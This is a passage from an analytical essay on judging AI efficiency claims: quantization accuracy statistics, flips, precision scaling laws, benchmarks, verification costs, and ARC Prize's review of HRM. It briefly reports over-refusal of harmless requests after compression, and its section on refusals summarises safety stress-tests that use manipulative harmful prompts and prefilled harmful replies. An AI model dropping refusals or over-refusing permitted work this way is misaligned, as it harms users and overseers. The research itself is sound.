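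The 890 bytes exclude a small 8-bit cache that each layer keeps for the most recent tokens. This cache stays the same size however long the text becomes. DeepSeek reports a different ratio, about 8 against V4-Flash, for cached text that providers keep on disks or in ordinary memory between requests. That ratio is possible partly because the model recalculates some recent results instead of storing them, which takes more computing time.

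V4.1-Flash has a smaller cache than V4-Flash but is a considerably larger model, with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in lookup tables. Even at 4 bits each, the 552 billion parameters would take 276 GB, as much as the main cache for about 310 million-token conversations. A provider with only a few users could therefore need more memory for the new model than for the old one.

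DeepSeek also reports that the arithmetic needed to produce one token rises by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. Here it counts an 8-bit operation as half an operation and a 4-bit one as a quarter, whereas the laws that set compute thresholds count both in full.

Those thresholds concern training, which took more compute. V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters per token when generating text, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D formula gives about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP for training, some 70 per cent more than for V4-Flash.

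## Whether a compressed model is as good as the original

Shrinking a model fourfold is an efficiency gain only if the smaller model can still do the same work. Developers usually support the claim that it can with a table of benchmark scores and the phrase "no loss of accuracy". The phrase can mean that a test was precise enough to rule out any loss that matters, or only that the test detected none. A small test often misses a real loss.

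### How precise a benchmark comparison is

Suppose a tester gives the original and the compressed model the same 1,000 questions. On most of them both models are right or both are wrong, and those questions cannot separate the two. The comparison depends on the discordant questions, which one model answers correctly and the other does not. If they make up a share q of n questions, and the two accuracies are close, the 95 per cent margin on the difference in accuracy is about

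1.96 × √(q / n)

| Questions | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | ±4.0 points | ±5.7 points | ±8.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 points | ±2.0 points | ±2.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.4 points | ±0.6 points | ±0.9 points |

A tester who has only the two total scores cannot use this formula. Treating two accuracies of about 70 per cent as if they came from separate sets of 1,000 questions gives a margin of ±4 points on the difference between them. Publishing both models' answers to each question can halve that margin without further testing.

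Many claims of lossless compression rest on less evidence than this. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested compressed reasoning models on five benchmarks and called an average drop of up to 1 per cent lossless. One of the five has 120 competition problems, so a single problem is worth 0.8 points. At 10 per cent discordance, even the average over all five is uncertain by almost 2 points. The noise is visible in their results. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 65.2 per cent on a graduate-level science test before one kind of 8-bit quantization and 70.7 per cent after it, although rounding the weights is very unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of science.

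### A margin fixed in advance

Developers can compare a compressed model with the original using a non-inferiority test, which drug researchers use to show that a cheaper medicine is no worse than the standard one. Before testing, the developer sets the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss in accuracy that will still count as "no loss". After testing, the developer calculates the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The compressed model passes only if every loss in that interval is smaller than the margin.

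A compressed model might score 0.3 points below the original, with one model right and the other wrong on 10 per cent of questions. If the test has 1,000 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 1.7. An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference, but the model fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point because a loss of 2 points remains quite possible. With 10,000 questions, the interval runs from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 0.3, so the model passes.

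A small sample therefore makes it easier for a developer to report "no significant difference" but harder to show non-inferiority. If the two models are equally accurate overall but differ on 10 per cent of questions, a developer needs about 7,800 questions for an 80 per cent chance of passing at a margin of 1 point, and about 2,000 at 2 points. The margin has to be set before the results are known, because anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin that it satisfies.

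Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used a two-sided version, an equivalence test, because a model that refuses too much is also worse. Kaya registered a margin of ±5 points and required the 90 per cent interval to lie inside it. In one test, which used an automated judge, the interval for the change in harmful replies from a 4-bit Llama model was −3.0 to +3.0 points, so the model passed. Human labels on a smaller sample gave almost the same central estimate, +0.7, but an interval from −9.1 to +10.7. Because that interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin, the human labels showed neither a significant change nor equivalence.

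### Answers that flip

The discordant questions also matter in themselves. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call them flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, and compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with versions produced by six quantization schemes, on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped between right and wrong. Flips were negligible under only one scheme, which rounded the weights to 8 bits and left the calculations at 16 bits.

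Compression corrects almost as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by how far a model's first choice leads its second in probability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the largest Llama 2 model's lead was 0.76 when it was right but only 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding acts like a small random disturbance, which changes an answer more easily when the lead is narrow. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 per cent of that model's correct answers and 13.2 per cent of its incorrect ones.

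Suppose a model with those rates starts at 60 per cent accuracy. It loses 3.0 points from correct answers that change. Its wrong answers also change on 5.3 per cent of the questions, and if between a third and a half of those become correct, it regains 1.8 to 2.6 points. Accuracy falls by about a point or less, while roughly 5 per cent of all answers switch between right and wrong.

Whether flips do harm depends on how the model is used. Someone who wants as many right answers as possible, on questions like those in the benchmark, loses nothing if as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Dutta and colleagues argue that flips are a sign of worse performance elsewhere, and found that most compressed versions of the largest Llama 2 model scored about 5 per cent lower in open conversation. But that test had only 80 questions, graded by another language model, and some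 smaller models scored higher after compression, so the evidence for a general decline is thin. There is a stronger case that flips harm anyone who relies on an earlier test of the original, because an auditor who approved the original's answers has not seen the ones that changed.

Flip rates are also hard to interpret without a reference point. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) found that even an 8-bit copy of a very small model changed 5.0 per cent of its answers, although its accuracy was 49.5 per cent against the original's 49.6. A 6-bit copy changed 15.8 per cent, again with almost no change in accuracy. Simple rounding to 4 bits reduced accuracy to 36.8 per cent. Larger models usually change fewer answers, and in *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026), a 4-bit model that answers questions about images changed only 265 of 9,000.

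Some developers instead report the KL divergence, which measures how far the compressed model's word probabilities have moved from the original's. It picks up changes too small to alter an answer. But *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows, across 802 compressed or perturbed versions, that the same divergence means fewer changed decisions on school mathematics than on ordinary text. Figures measured on different texts are therefore not comparable.

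### Pruned models that recognise an answer but do not produce it

A model's average score can also stay about the same while its performance on a small group of cases gets much worse. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) showed this for image recognition. Pruning barely changed the networks' overall accuracy, but the errors it added disproportionately affected certain classes and unusual images.

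The format of a test can hide the damage that compression does to a language model. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and asked it 200 questions in each of nine languages. In one format, the model had to write the answer itself. In another, software selected the answer to which the model gave the highest probability out of four options. When the model had to write its answers, pruning reduced its accuracy by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

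Wen and colleagues then took the questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats, and counted how many the pruned model got right only when it was shown the options.

| Language | Still correct only as multiple choice |
|---|---|
| Bengali | 50% |
| Swahili | 39% |
| Arabic | 35% |
| Russian | 34% |
| English | 12% |

Average multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 90.0 to 86.8 per cent, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed most of this. In the affected cases, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped from first to third or fourth among the model's candidates, and the software always picks the first. When Wen and colleagues drew ten varied answers instead, the right one appeared among them for 56.3 per cent of questions, almost the same as the original model's 57.0. Pruning had mostly lowered the ranking of the right answers without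 removing them. In Swahili, showing the model one worked example cut the gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The scoring required the reference answer to appear word for word, so some of the lost answers may be vaguer or differently worded rather than wrong. In Wen and colleagues' example, the original model's answer for when the Azores were discovered is "around 1427" and the pruned model's is "the 15th century". The second answer is true but counts as a failure. Removing half the weights without retraining is also a severe form of compression. The pattern recurred in two other model families and on a second set of questions. But the smallest Qwen models also lost their multiple-choice accuracy, so an ordinary benchmark would have exposed the damage there.

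### Long reasoning and long texts

A small error rate matters more in long answers. If compression adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per token of a mistake that ruins the answer, it ruins 0.1 per cent of 100-token answers and 9.5 per cent of 10,000-token answers. This assumes the model never notices its mistakes, although reasoning models often do. *Right On Q* (2026) describes errors compounding in models compressed to 2 and 3 bits, which produce wrong or unfinished solutions on tasks that need thousands of tokens.

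The measured losses are small at 8 bits, and often at 4. Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With the best available method, quantizing weights, calculations and cache to 8 bits kept the average score within 1 point of the original at every model size. Storing only the weights at 4 bits lowered the average by 0.8 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 1.4 for the 1.5-billion one. At 3 bits, the losses grew to about 3 points for the larger model and more than 10 for the smaller. Losses were greater on harder tasks. With weights, calculations and cache all at 4 bits, the larger model lost 4.2 points on competition problems and none on primary-school arithmetic.

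Compression can also make answers longer, which reduces the saving. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.5 per cent with 16-bit weights and 62.2 or 65.2 per cent with 4-bit weights, depending on the method. With 3-bit weights, its accuracy fell to 56 to 57 per cent and its answers were about 22 per cent longer. If the time per token fell in proportion to the bits, by a factor of 5.3, the time per answer would fall by a factor of only 4.4.

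Long inputs are a harder test than long answers. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on about 9,700 examples, many with more than 64,000 tokens. Both 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than 1 point on average. At 4 bits, the average drop was 1.8 points with AWQ and 2.7 with GPTQ, which both use sample text to decide how to round, and 6.9 with BNB-nf4, a simpler format.

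That last average combines very different results. On a task of finding facts in long texts, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell 59 points with BNB-nf4, while the score of Qwen 2.5 72B, which is nearly the same size, rose 0.6 points with the same format. Scores on this task fell 2.1 to 4.6 points in English with the 4-bit methods, but 14 points in other widely written languages with BNB-nf4. A developer who tested only the Qwen model, or only English, could honestly have reported almost no loss.

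One test in the same experiments could not reveal much damage from compression. The original models scored around 30 per cent on questions about whole novels, where guessing would score 25 per cent. They had little accuracy to lose, so a small drop on this test is not evidence that compression is safe.

### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and ordinary quality scores do not measure whether this training survives compression. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by more than 10 points.

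| Compressed model | Change in text quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 points | −61.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions were in this group, but refusals changed by less than 3 points in the 5- to 8-bit versions in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. All the models were small, and other language models did the grading. The quality score in the table mostly reflects how closely the wording resembles a reference text, so it is a weak measure of ability too.

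Kadadekar's 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 3B refused far less than the original, but Kaya's 4-bit version of the same model complied with 34.8 per cent of a set of manipulative harmful prompts, down from 45.0 per cent for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen model was more likely than the original to continue a harmful reply when the tester supplied its opening words. The two studies used different prompts and different rounding methods, and the rounding method alone can change the outcome. When Kaya replaced the real rounding errors with random ones of the same size, behaviour shifted in either direction, with an average change close to zero. A different 4-bit format did not shift either model's behaviour. "4-bit" is therefore too imprecise a description for a safety claim, and a test of one compressed version does not cover another.

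Compression can change which requests a model refuses, just as it can change which answers it gives. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) covers compression of the cache, the use for which Google promoted TurboQuant. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6 to 33.4 per cent, but the model complied with 20.2 per cent of the requests it had previously refused. New refusals of other requests offset most of that change in the overall rate. Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4 per cent of the requests it had previously refused. With a 2-bit cache, most of the models tested lost the large majority of their refusals.

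Other behaviour also deteriorates at low precision. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), 3-bit versions of three models gave stereotyped answers on 6 to 21 per cent of the test items on which the originals had shown no bias. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that medical safety refusals fell substantially at 4 bits in two of five models. However, refusal rates among the uncompressed models ranged from 10 to 75 per cent, a wider spread than any change due to quantization, so the choice of model can matter more than the compression.

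### Why some models lose more than others

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to predict the damage from a model's size and training. They trained 465 small language models, quantized them to various precisions and fitted this equation for the rise in loss:

δ = K × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

D and N again stand for training tokens and parameters, P is the number of bits per weight after quantization, and K, a, b and c are positive constants. The damage grows exponentially as P falls. It also grows with training data and shrinks with model size. Because a and b are similar, the combined effect of data and size depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter.

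Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. According to the equation, extra training lowers the original model's loss by less and less, while the damage from quantization keeps growing, so beyond some point more training makes the compressed model worse. Developers now train small models on far more text than older rules advised, such as nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter for Llama 3 8B. If the equation held for such models, compression would become steadily less useful.

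Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute the role of training data in quantization damage. They quantized hundreds of saved intermediate versions of public models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the damage stayed roughly constant over most of an 11-trillion-token run, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end.

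They also trained their own models. With Kumar and colleagues' schedule, in which the learning rate falls throughout training, damage again grew with the amount of training data. With a constant rate and a short final decay, it grew more slowly in a model of 70 million parameters and not at all in one of 160 million. Higher learning rates and averaging several saved versions both reduced the damage. The likely reason is that a falling learning rate leads the model to a solution where small changes to the weights raise the loss more steeply. These experiments remove the main reason for expecting compression to fail as training runs grow, though they do not show that data never matters.

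The other half of the theory has lasted better. Kumar and colleagues treat training at low precision as a loss of parameters:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/g))

where N_eff is the effective number of parameters, P now the precision of the weights during training, and g a constant. With plenty of bits N_eff is close to N, and with few it drops quickly. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) keeps this idea and fits a similar law to models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. Kumar and colleagues estimate that training below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to reach the same loss. They count a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, so their bill rises less than the model does. The laws on compute thresholds count every operation in full, and by that count the larger model would take more than four times the training compute on the same text.

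### Quality loss as discarded training compute

The conversion from loss to compute used for comparing optimizers also applies when compression raises a model's loss. With the same exponent of 0.05, a compressed model whose loss is 1 per cent higher than the original's performs as if it had been trained with 18 per cent less compute. A 10 per cent rise in loss is equivalent to training with 85 per cent less compute.

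The dense model with 400 billion parameters from the first section needs 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If compression raises its loss by 1 per cent, it performs like a model trained with 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The difference, 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, is about twice the compute used in DeepSeek-V3's main training run. A non-inferiority margin can also be set in terms of training compute. For example, a margin of 5 per cent of training compute would allow loss to rise by about 0.26 per cent.

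The rise in loss has to be measured relative to the original loss because, as Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues point out, the same absolute increase wastes more compute when the loss is already low. An increase of 0.03 wastes 18 per cent of the compute at a loss of 3.0, but 26 per cent at a loss of 2.0. Uncertainty in the exponent also makes the conversion uncertain, and the conversion covers only average prediction error. In Kaya's experiments, a Llama model with half the usual rounding error had almost unchanged prediction error, but its rate of compliance with the manipulative prompts was already 5.8 percentage points lower.

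Compressing a model can still be worthwhile for a provider with limited memory, even though it discards compute. The provider has to choose between a large compressed model and a small uncompressed one, and the large one usually performs better. Liu and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model at 3 bits takes up about as much memory as a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, but scores about 17 points higher on a programming test. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) compared models by their total number of bits and found that moderately sized models at 4 bits gave the most trustworthy estimates of their own uncertainty. These models also performed well when the questions contained typing errors or slang. This supports 4 bits as a sensible use of memory, but it doesn't show that a 4-bit model is as good as its own original.

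## Reporting rules and tests that would verify a claim

Readers could have corrected many inflated efficiency claims themselves if the developers had reported a few facts beside the headline number. A reader who knows that TurboQuant's eightfold speed-up compares 4-bit keys with 32-bit ones, or that the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 covers only the final run, can adjust for this without special access. Other claims need a new measurement, which can take anything from an hour of an analyst's time to tens of millions of dollars.

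Few outsiders can repeat a large training run exactly, so *Performance Reproducibility in HPC and Deep Learning* (Hoefler, 2019) proposes a lower standard called interpretability. Under this standard, a paper should tell other scientists enough to understand the experiment, draw their own conclusions and judge how certain the result is.

### A disclosure standard on one page

Bailey's nine guidelines for supercomputer papers apply to AI with few changes. The table adapts them into items a developer can fill in on one page.

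| Item | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Resource saved | Operations, chip hours, money, energy, memory or response time, in absolute amounts before and after |
| Matched baseline | The old method's name, date and code, and any difference in data, model size or hardware |
| Tuning budget | The number of trial runs and the range of settings tried, for each side of the comparison |
| Precision | Bits per number on each side, and why the shorter format is accurate enough |
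| Hardware | Type and number of chips, software versions, and what the timer covered |
| Scale range | The smallest and largest training compute at which both methods ran, with the gain at each |
| Costs excluded | Earlier experiments, borrowed models, text written by other models, staff |
| Quality margin | The largest loss that counts as "no loss", fixed before testing, and the confidence interval |
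| Measured or projected | For every number, whether someone measured it or calculated it from another |

The tuning budget is easier to report for AI than it was for supercomputers. Bailey asked for comparable levels of tuning, which in his field meant programmers' effort. Tuning a training method consists mostly of trial runs, which a developer can count. Copying the baseline's settings from an old paper is not tuning. *How Far Away Are Truly Hyperparameter-Free Learning Algorithms?* tested methods that choose their own learning rate and found that they performed poorly when the other settings came from the literature.

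The baseline should also run in software written for it. Bailey noted that a parallel program often takes 20 per cent longer on one processor than a non-parallel program, because the parallel program still sends messages to itself. Code built for a more elaborate model can slow a plain one in the same way.

The most important items fit in the headline claim. A developer might write that a new optimizer reaches the same loss as AdamW with 30 per cent fewer operations (95 per cent interval 24 to 36), after 50 tuning runs for each optimizer, in models trained with 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. A journalist who copies only that sentence will still have the baseline and the scale.

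### Benchmarks with referees

A disclosure form relies on the developer's honesty and care, whereas a benchmark adds an outside check. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University started DAWNBench because most tests of deep learning then measured either speed or accuracy. Stanford DAWN's *Deep Learning Pitfalls Encountered while Developing DAWNBench* explains that larger batches or lower-precision numbers can let a computer process more images per second while the model never becomes accurate. DAWNBench therefore measured how long a model took to train to a fixed accuracy. By that measure, two techniques that should together have made training five times faster made it only 1.62 times faster.

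MLPerf, now the main benchmark for AI hardware, uses the same principle. In MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, companies report how long their systems take to train a given model to a quality target. They repeat each test because the time varies with the random seed. The closed division fixes the model, the data and many of the settings. In the open division, entrants can change the model or the method but must reach the same target. Entrants see one another's code and logs before publication and can object to them, and a rival chip maker has the skill and motive to spot rule violations.

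MLPerf Inference, the companion benchmark for running trained models, adds audits of selected entries. Its closed division bans retraining and typically requires a compressed model to keep at least 99 per cent of the reference model's accuracy. This margin is fixed in advance, but only the measured score has to meet it, whereas a non-inferiority test requires the whole confidence interval to stay within the margin.

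An MLPerf time depends on the chips, network, software and settings, so a faster result does not show that training took fewer operations. Companies choose which tests to enter. The tests on the largest language models have covered only part of a full training run, and no entry shows how much computing the company used to prepare for the test.

AlgoPerf, another MLCommons benchmark, compares training methods on fixed hardware. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists eight tasks, including translation, speech recognition, predicting clicks on advertisements and reconstructing medical scans. The organisers ran every entry themselves on identical machines with eight Nvidia V100 chips. Entrants had to keep the model as given but could change how its parameters are updated, how the optimizer starts, which examples go into a batch and how large the batch is.

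AlgoPerf has two sets of rules on tuning. Under external tuning, entrants submit one range of settings for all tasks. The organisers try five combinations from that range and keep the fastest. They repeat this process five times with new random seeds and take the median. Under self-tuning, the method gets no outside help, and any time it spends adjusting itself counts as training time.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which had 18 entries from ten teams. Distributed Shampoo, which treats parameters as matrices much as Muon does, won the external contest with about 28 per cent less training time than a tuned relative of AdamW. This is a speedup of about 1.4 times, which matches the largest that Wen and colleagues found for any optimizer in their re-test. Schedule-Free AdamW was the only entry in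 the self-tuning contest to beat the baseline, and won with an 8 per cent saving.

No entry reached the target on all eight tasks, and an average can hide such failures. One method, CASPR Adaptive, earned a valid score on only four tasks but had the third-best average speed-up, because the average counts a failed run as a success just after the time limit. The official score instead reflects how often an entry comes close to the fastest time.

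Entrants could use either of two programming frameworks, JAX or PyTorch. Without careful engineering, the same task could differ in speed between them by as much as 60 per cent, and the choice of framework could have mattered more than the choice of optimizer. The organisers reduced most of the differences to within 12 per cent.

The AlgoPerf competition took 4,270 training runs and about 394,000 chip hours. To reduce the compute needed for later rounds, Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend three repetitions instead of five, which would save 40 per cent, and fewer variant tasks. They also suggest adding language models of the kind behind chatbots, which the first round lacked. MLCommons has since replaced the one-off contest with a rolling leaderboard. AlgoPerf still can't test a new model design or better data, and tasks that fit on one machine cannot show whether a gain holds at the scale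 of a compute threshold.

### Six checks and what they cost

Most efficiency claims about large language models fall outside both benchmarks. The table lists six checks, roughly in order of difficulty. A checker can stop once the result is clear enough to make the decision.

| Check | What it can settle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Whether the stated chips, hours, parameters and tokens fit together | Whether figures that fit are true |
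| Rerun of released code | Whether the code gives the stated result | Whether the baseline was fair |
| Replication with a matched baseline | The size of the gain at one scale | The gain at other scales |
| Scaling ladder | Whether the gain grows, holds or shrinks | The gain far beyond the largest run |
| Evaluation on unseen tasks | Whether the ability extends beyond the published tests | How much compute produced it |
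| Logs and hardware records | What a closed developer ran | Work that left no trace in the records |

The cost of the middle checks depends mainly on training compute. A modern data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a well-run training job, so

GPU hours = C / (3,600 × 4 × 10^14)

The table applies a rent of $2.60 an hour, the middle of the April 2026 range for an H100.

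| Training compute of one run | GPU hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 69 | $180 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 6,900 | $18,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 694,000 | $1.8 million |
| 10^25 FLOP (European threshold) | 6.9 million | $18 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (American states' threshold) | 69 million | $180 million |

**Arithmetic** needs only public figures and a data sheet. It showed that DeepSeek-V3's reported GPU hours were physically possible.

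A rerun takes about as much compute as the original run, which is very little for a small model. It can reveal that a program is fast because of a bug. Stanford DAWN tried one framework's high-performance version of a standard image classifier and found that a bug left its accuracy 5 per cent below the original's. A benchmark that measured only speed would have ranked that version highly.

**Replication with a matched baseline** requires at least two runs, with equal tuning for both methods and several seeds. The checker should decide how to analyse the results before seeing them, because people tend to stop looking for errors once they get the number they expect. In an example Bailey gives, measurements of the speed of light in the late 1930s and 1940s converged on about 299,760 kilometres per second, 32 below the true value, and moved to the right figure only after the Second World War.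 Agreement between several replications is therefore less convincing if each team knew the previous answer.

**A scaling ladder** might have four rungs, from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP per run. The checker tries 30 settings for each method at each of the two lowest rungs and ten at the third. The checker then makes three final runs per method at each of these three rungs and one per method at the top. This takes about 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 37,000 GPU hours, and costs about $96,000, half of it for tuning. The true cost would be somewhat higher because small runs use the chips less efficiently.

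The checker then fits a line to the logarithm of the gain, G:

ln G = a + s × x

where x is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute and s shows how the gain changes with scale. If the measured ln G at each rung has a standard error σ, the fitted line at a new point x has a standard error of

σ × √( 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² )

where n is the number of rungs, xᵢ their positions and x̄ the average position. The second term makes the uncertainty grow with distance from the tested range.

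Suppose the ladder gives gains of 1.40, 1.35, 1.30 and 1.25, each with a standard error of 5 per cent. The gain seems to shrink, but it might be constant, because the 95 per cent interval for s runs from −0.08 to slightly above zero. The line predicts a gain of 1.20 (interval 1.07 to 1.36) at 10^23 FLOP, ten times the largest run, and 1.12 (0.91 to 1.37) at the European threshold of 10^25. At that threshold, the new method could be useless or as good as in the smallest runs. Another pair of runs at 10^24 FLOP would cost about $3.6 million and halve the uncertainty at the threshold. These estimates all assume that the line stays straight, which no statistical formula can guarantee.

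**Evaluation on unseen tasks** needs little computing. The expense lies in writing new questions and keeping them secret.

Inspectors can verify a claim about a closed model only from **logs and hardware records**. They can compare the training log with the saved versions of the model, the cluster's job records and the electricity bill. Cryptography may eventually reduce the trust this requires. In one approach, the developer saves the model at regular intervals during training and publishes a digital fingerprint of each version, so that nobody can alter it later without detection. An inspector then recomputes randomly chosen stretches of training. If 5 per cent of the stretches are false, 60 random picks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. For a run of 10^25 FLOP divided into 10,000 stretches, recomputing 60 would cost about $108,000, against $18 million for the whole run.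 Other techniques aim to prove that a computation took place without revealing the model, but they are far too slow for large training runs.

Such proofs can show that the recorded operations took place, which helps when a developer is accused of inventing a training run. They can't rule out unreported computing, such as training a teacher model on another cluster, so an inspector also needs an account of what all the company's chips were doing.

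### ARC Prize's check of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

One efficiency claim has had an unusually thorough public check. In June 2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a network of the same name (HRM) from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. The network has only 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples. The paper reported that HRM scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, scored 34.5 per cent.

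Wang and colleagues attributed the result to a design inspired by the brain. A slow module sets the overall plan, a fast module works out the details, and the two exchange results several times before the model answers. Posts on X about the paper received over 4 million views.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit organisation behind the puzzles, had the code, so it could first rerun HRM on 100 hidden puzzles that the developers had never seen. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32 per cent of them, compared with the 41 per cent claimed for the 400 public puzzles. The run took 9 hours 16 minutes and cost $148.50. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, HRM scored 2 per cent.

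The 9-point drop is weak evidence of overfitting. With 100 hidden tasks and 400 public ones, the difference has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 10 points, and nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. ARC Prize put the drop at the high end of normal variation and called the 32 per cent score impressive for such a small model.

It then ran ablations on the public tasks, changing one part of the system at a time to find out where the score came from.

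| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Let the model revise its answer once during training instead of never | 13 points better |
| Allow eight rounds of revision instead of one round | Score doubles |
| Train only on the 400 evaluation tasks, without 560 others | 31 per cent instead of 41 |
| Use 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |
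| Use 30 copies | Within 4 per cent of the maximum |

The two-module design that gave the model its name contributed little. The Transformer had the same number of parameters but used less compute, and ARC Prize had not tuned it. Both differences favour HRM, so the design may contribute even less than 5 points. Most of the benefit came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back for revision, which the paper had described only briefly. The loop mattered mainly during training. A model trained with 16 rounds of revision scored more than 15 points higher than one trained without revision, even when both answered in a single round.

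The ablations also changed the meaning of "1,000 examples". HRM trained on 960 tasks, each in up to 1,000 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions, and its training data included the example pairs from the tasks on which it was later tested. The puzzles are supposed to come with examples, and the model never saw the answers it had to produce, so this was not cheating. But HRM adjusts its parameters to fit those examples, whereas a chatbot reads them in its prompt. HRM also receives a label for each puzzle in place of the examples, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose label was absent from training. The score shows that a small network can be trained with little compute to solve a known set of puzzles, which is much narrower than general reasoning at a thousandth of the usual size.

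The developers cooperated with the check. According to ARC Prize, they explained that giving the model examples instead of labels was a difficult engineering problem. They said that in earlier versions, examples had worked well with larger sets of similar puzzles, but labels had worked significantly better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize did not test that claim. The developers were also working on separating training from use, which would lower the cost of each test.

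Later work supports the main finding. *Less is More* (2025) describes a simpler successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which ARC Prize lists at 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two sets of ablations as evidence that the separate modules are not the main cause of HRM's performance. TRM is narrow in the same way as HRM. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), replacing the correct puzzle label with a blank or random one reduced TRM's accuracy to zero. Voting among 1,000 answers to altered versions of each puzzle added 10.75 points to its score.

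HRM's claim had no direct bearing on compute thresholds, which apply to general-purpose models. The developers' next claim does.

### Filling in the form for HRM-Text

*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-module design to language. It reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, trained for about $1,500, rivals open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters while using 96 to 432 times less training compute.

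A regulator who used the usual formula for training compute, 6 × N × D, would undercount a model like HRM-Text by a factor of three, because such a model uses its parameters repeatedly for each token. For a billion parameters (N) and 60 billion tokens (D), the formula gives 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about a third of the 10^21 that the paper reports. In HRM-Text, each token passes through eight module steps, and each step uses half the parameters at two operations per parameter, so the forward pass takes eight operations per parameter. The backward pass covers only the last five steps, at four operations for each parameter used, which adds ten. The total is 18 × 10^9 × (6 × 10^10), or 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, in line with the paper.

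The hardware figures are also consistent. Sixteen H100 chips running for 46 hours use 736 GPU hours. Performing 10^21 FLOP in that time requires 3.8 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, or 38 per cent of the peak. At $2.60 per GPU hour, the run would cost about $1,900.

The arithmetic behind the compute saving is therefore correct, but the headline ratio compares models that differ in almost everything. Wang and colleagues also provide matched baselines, and comparing against those gives a different result. Each model in the upper part of the table below was trained on the same data with about 10^21 FLOP. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU is a broad exam.

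| Model | Compute, relative to HRM-Text | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 1 | 40.6 | 48.4 | 35.4 |
| Transformer, trained to predict answers only | 1 | 47.7 | 69.8 | 47.0 |
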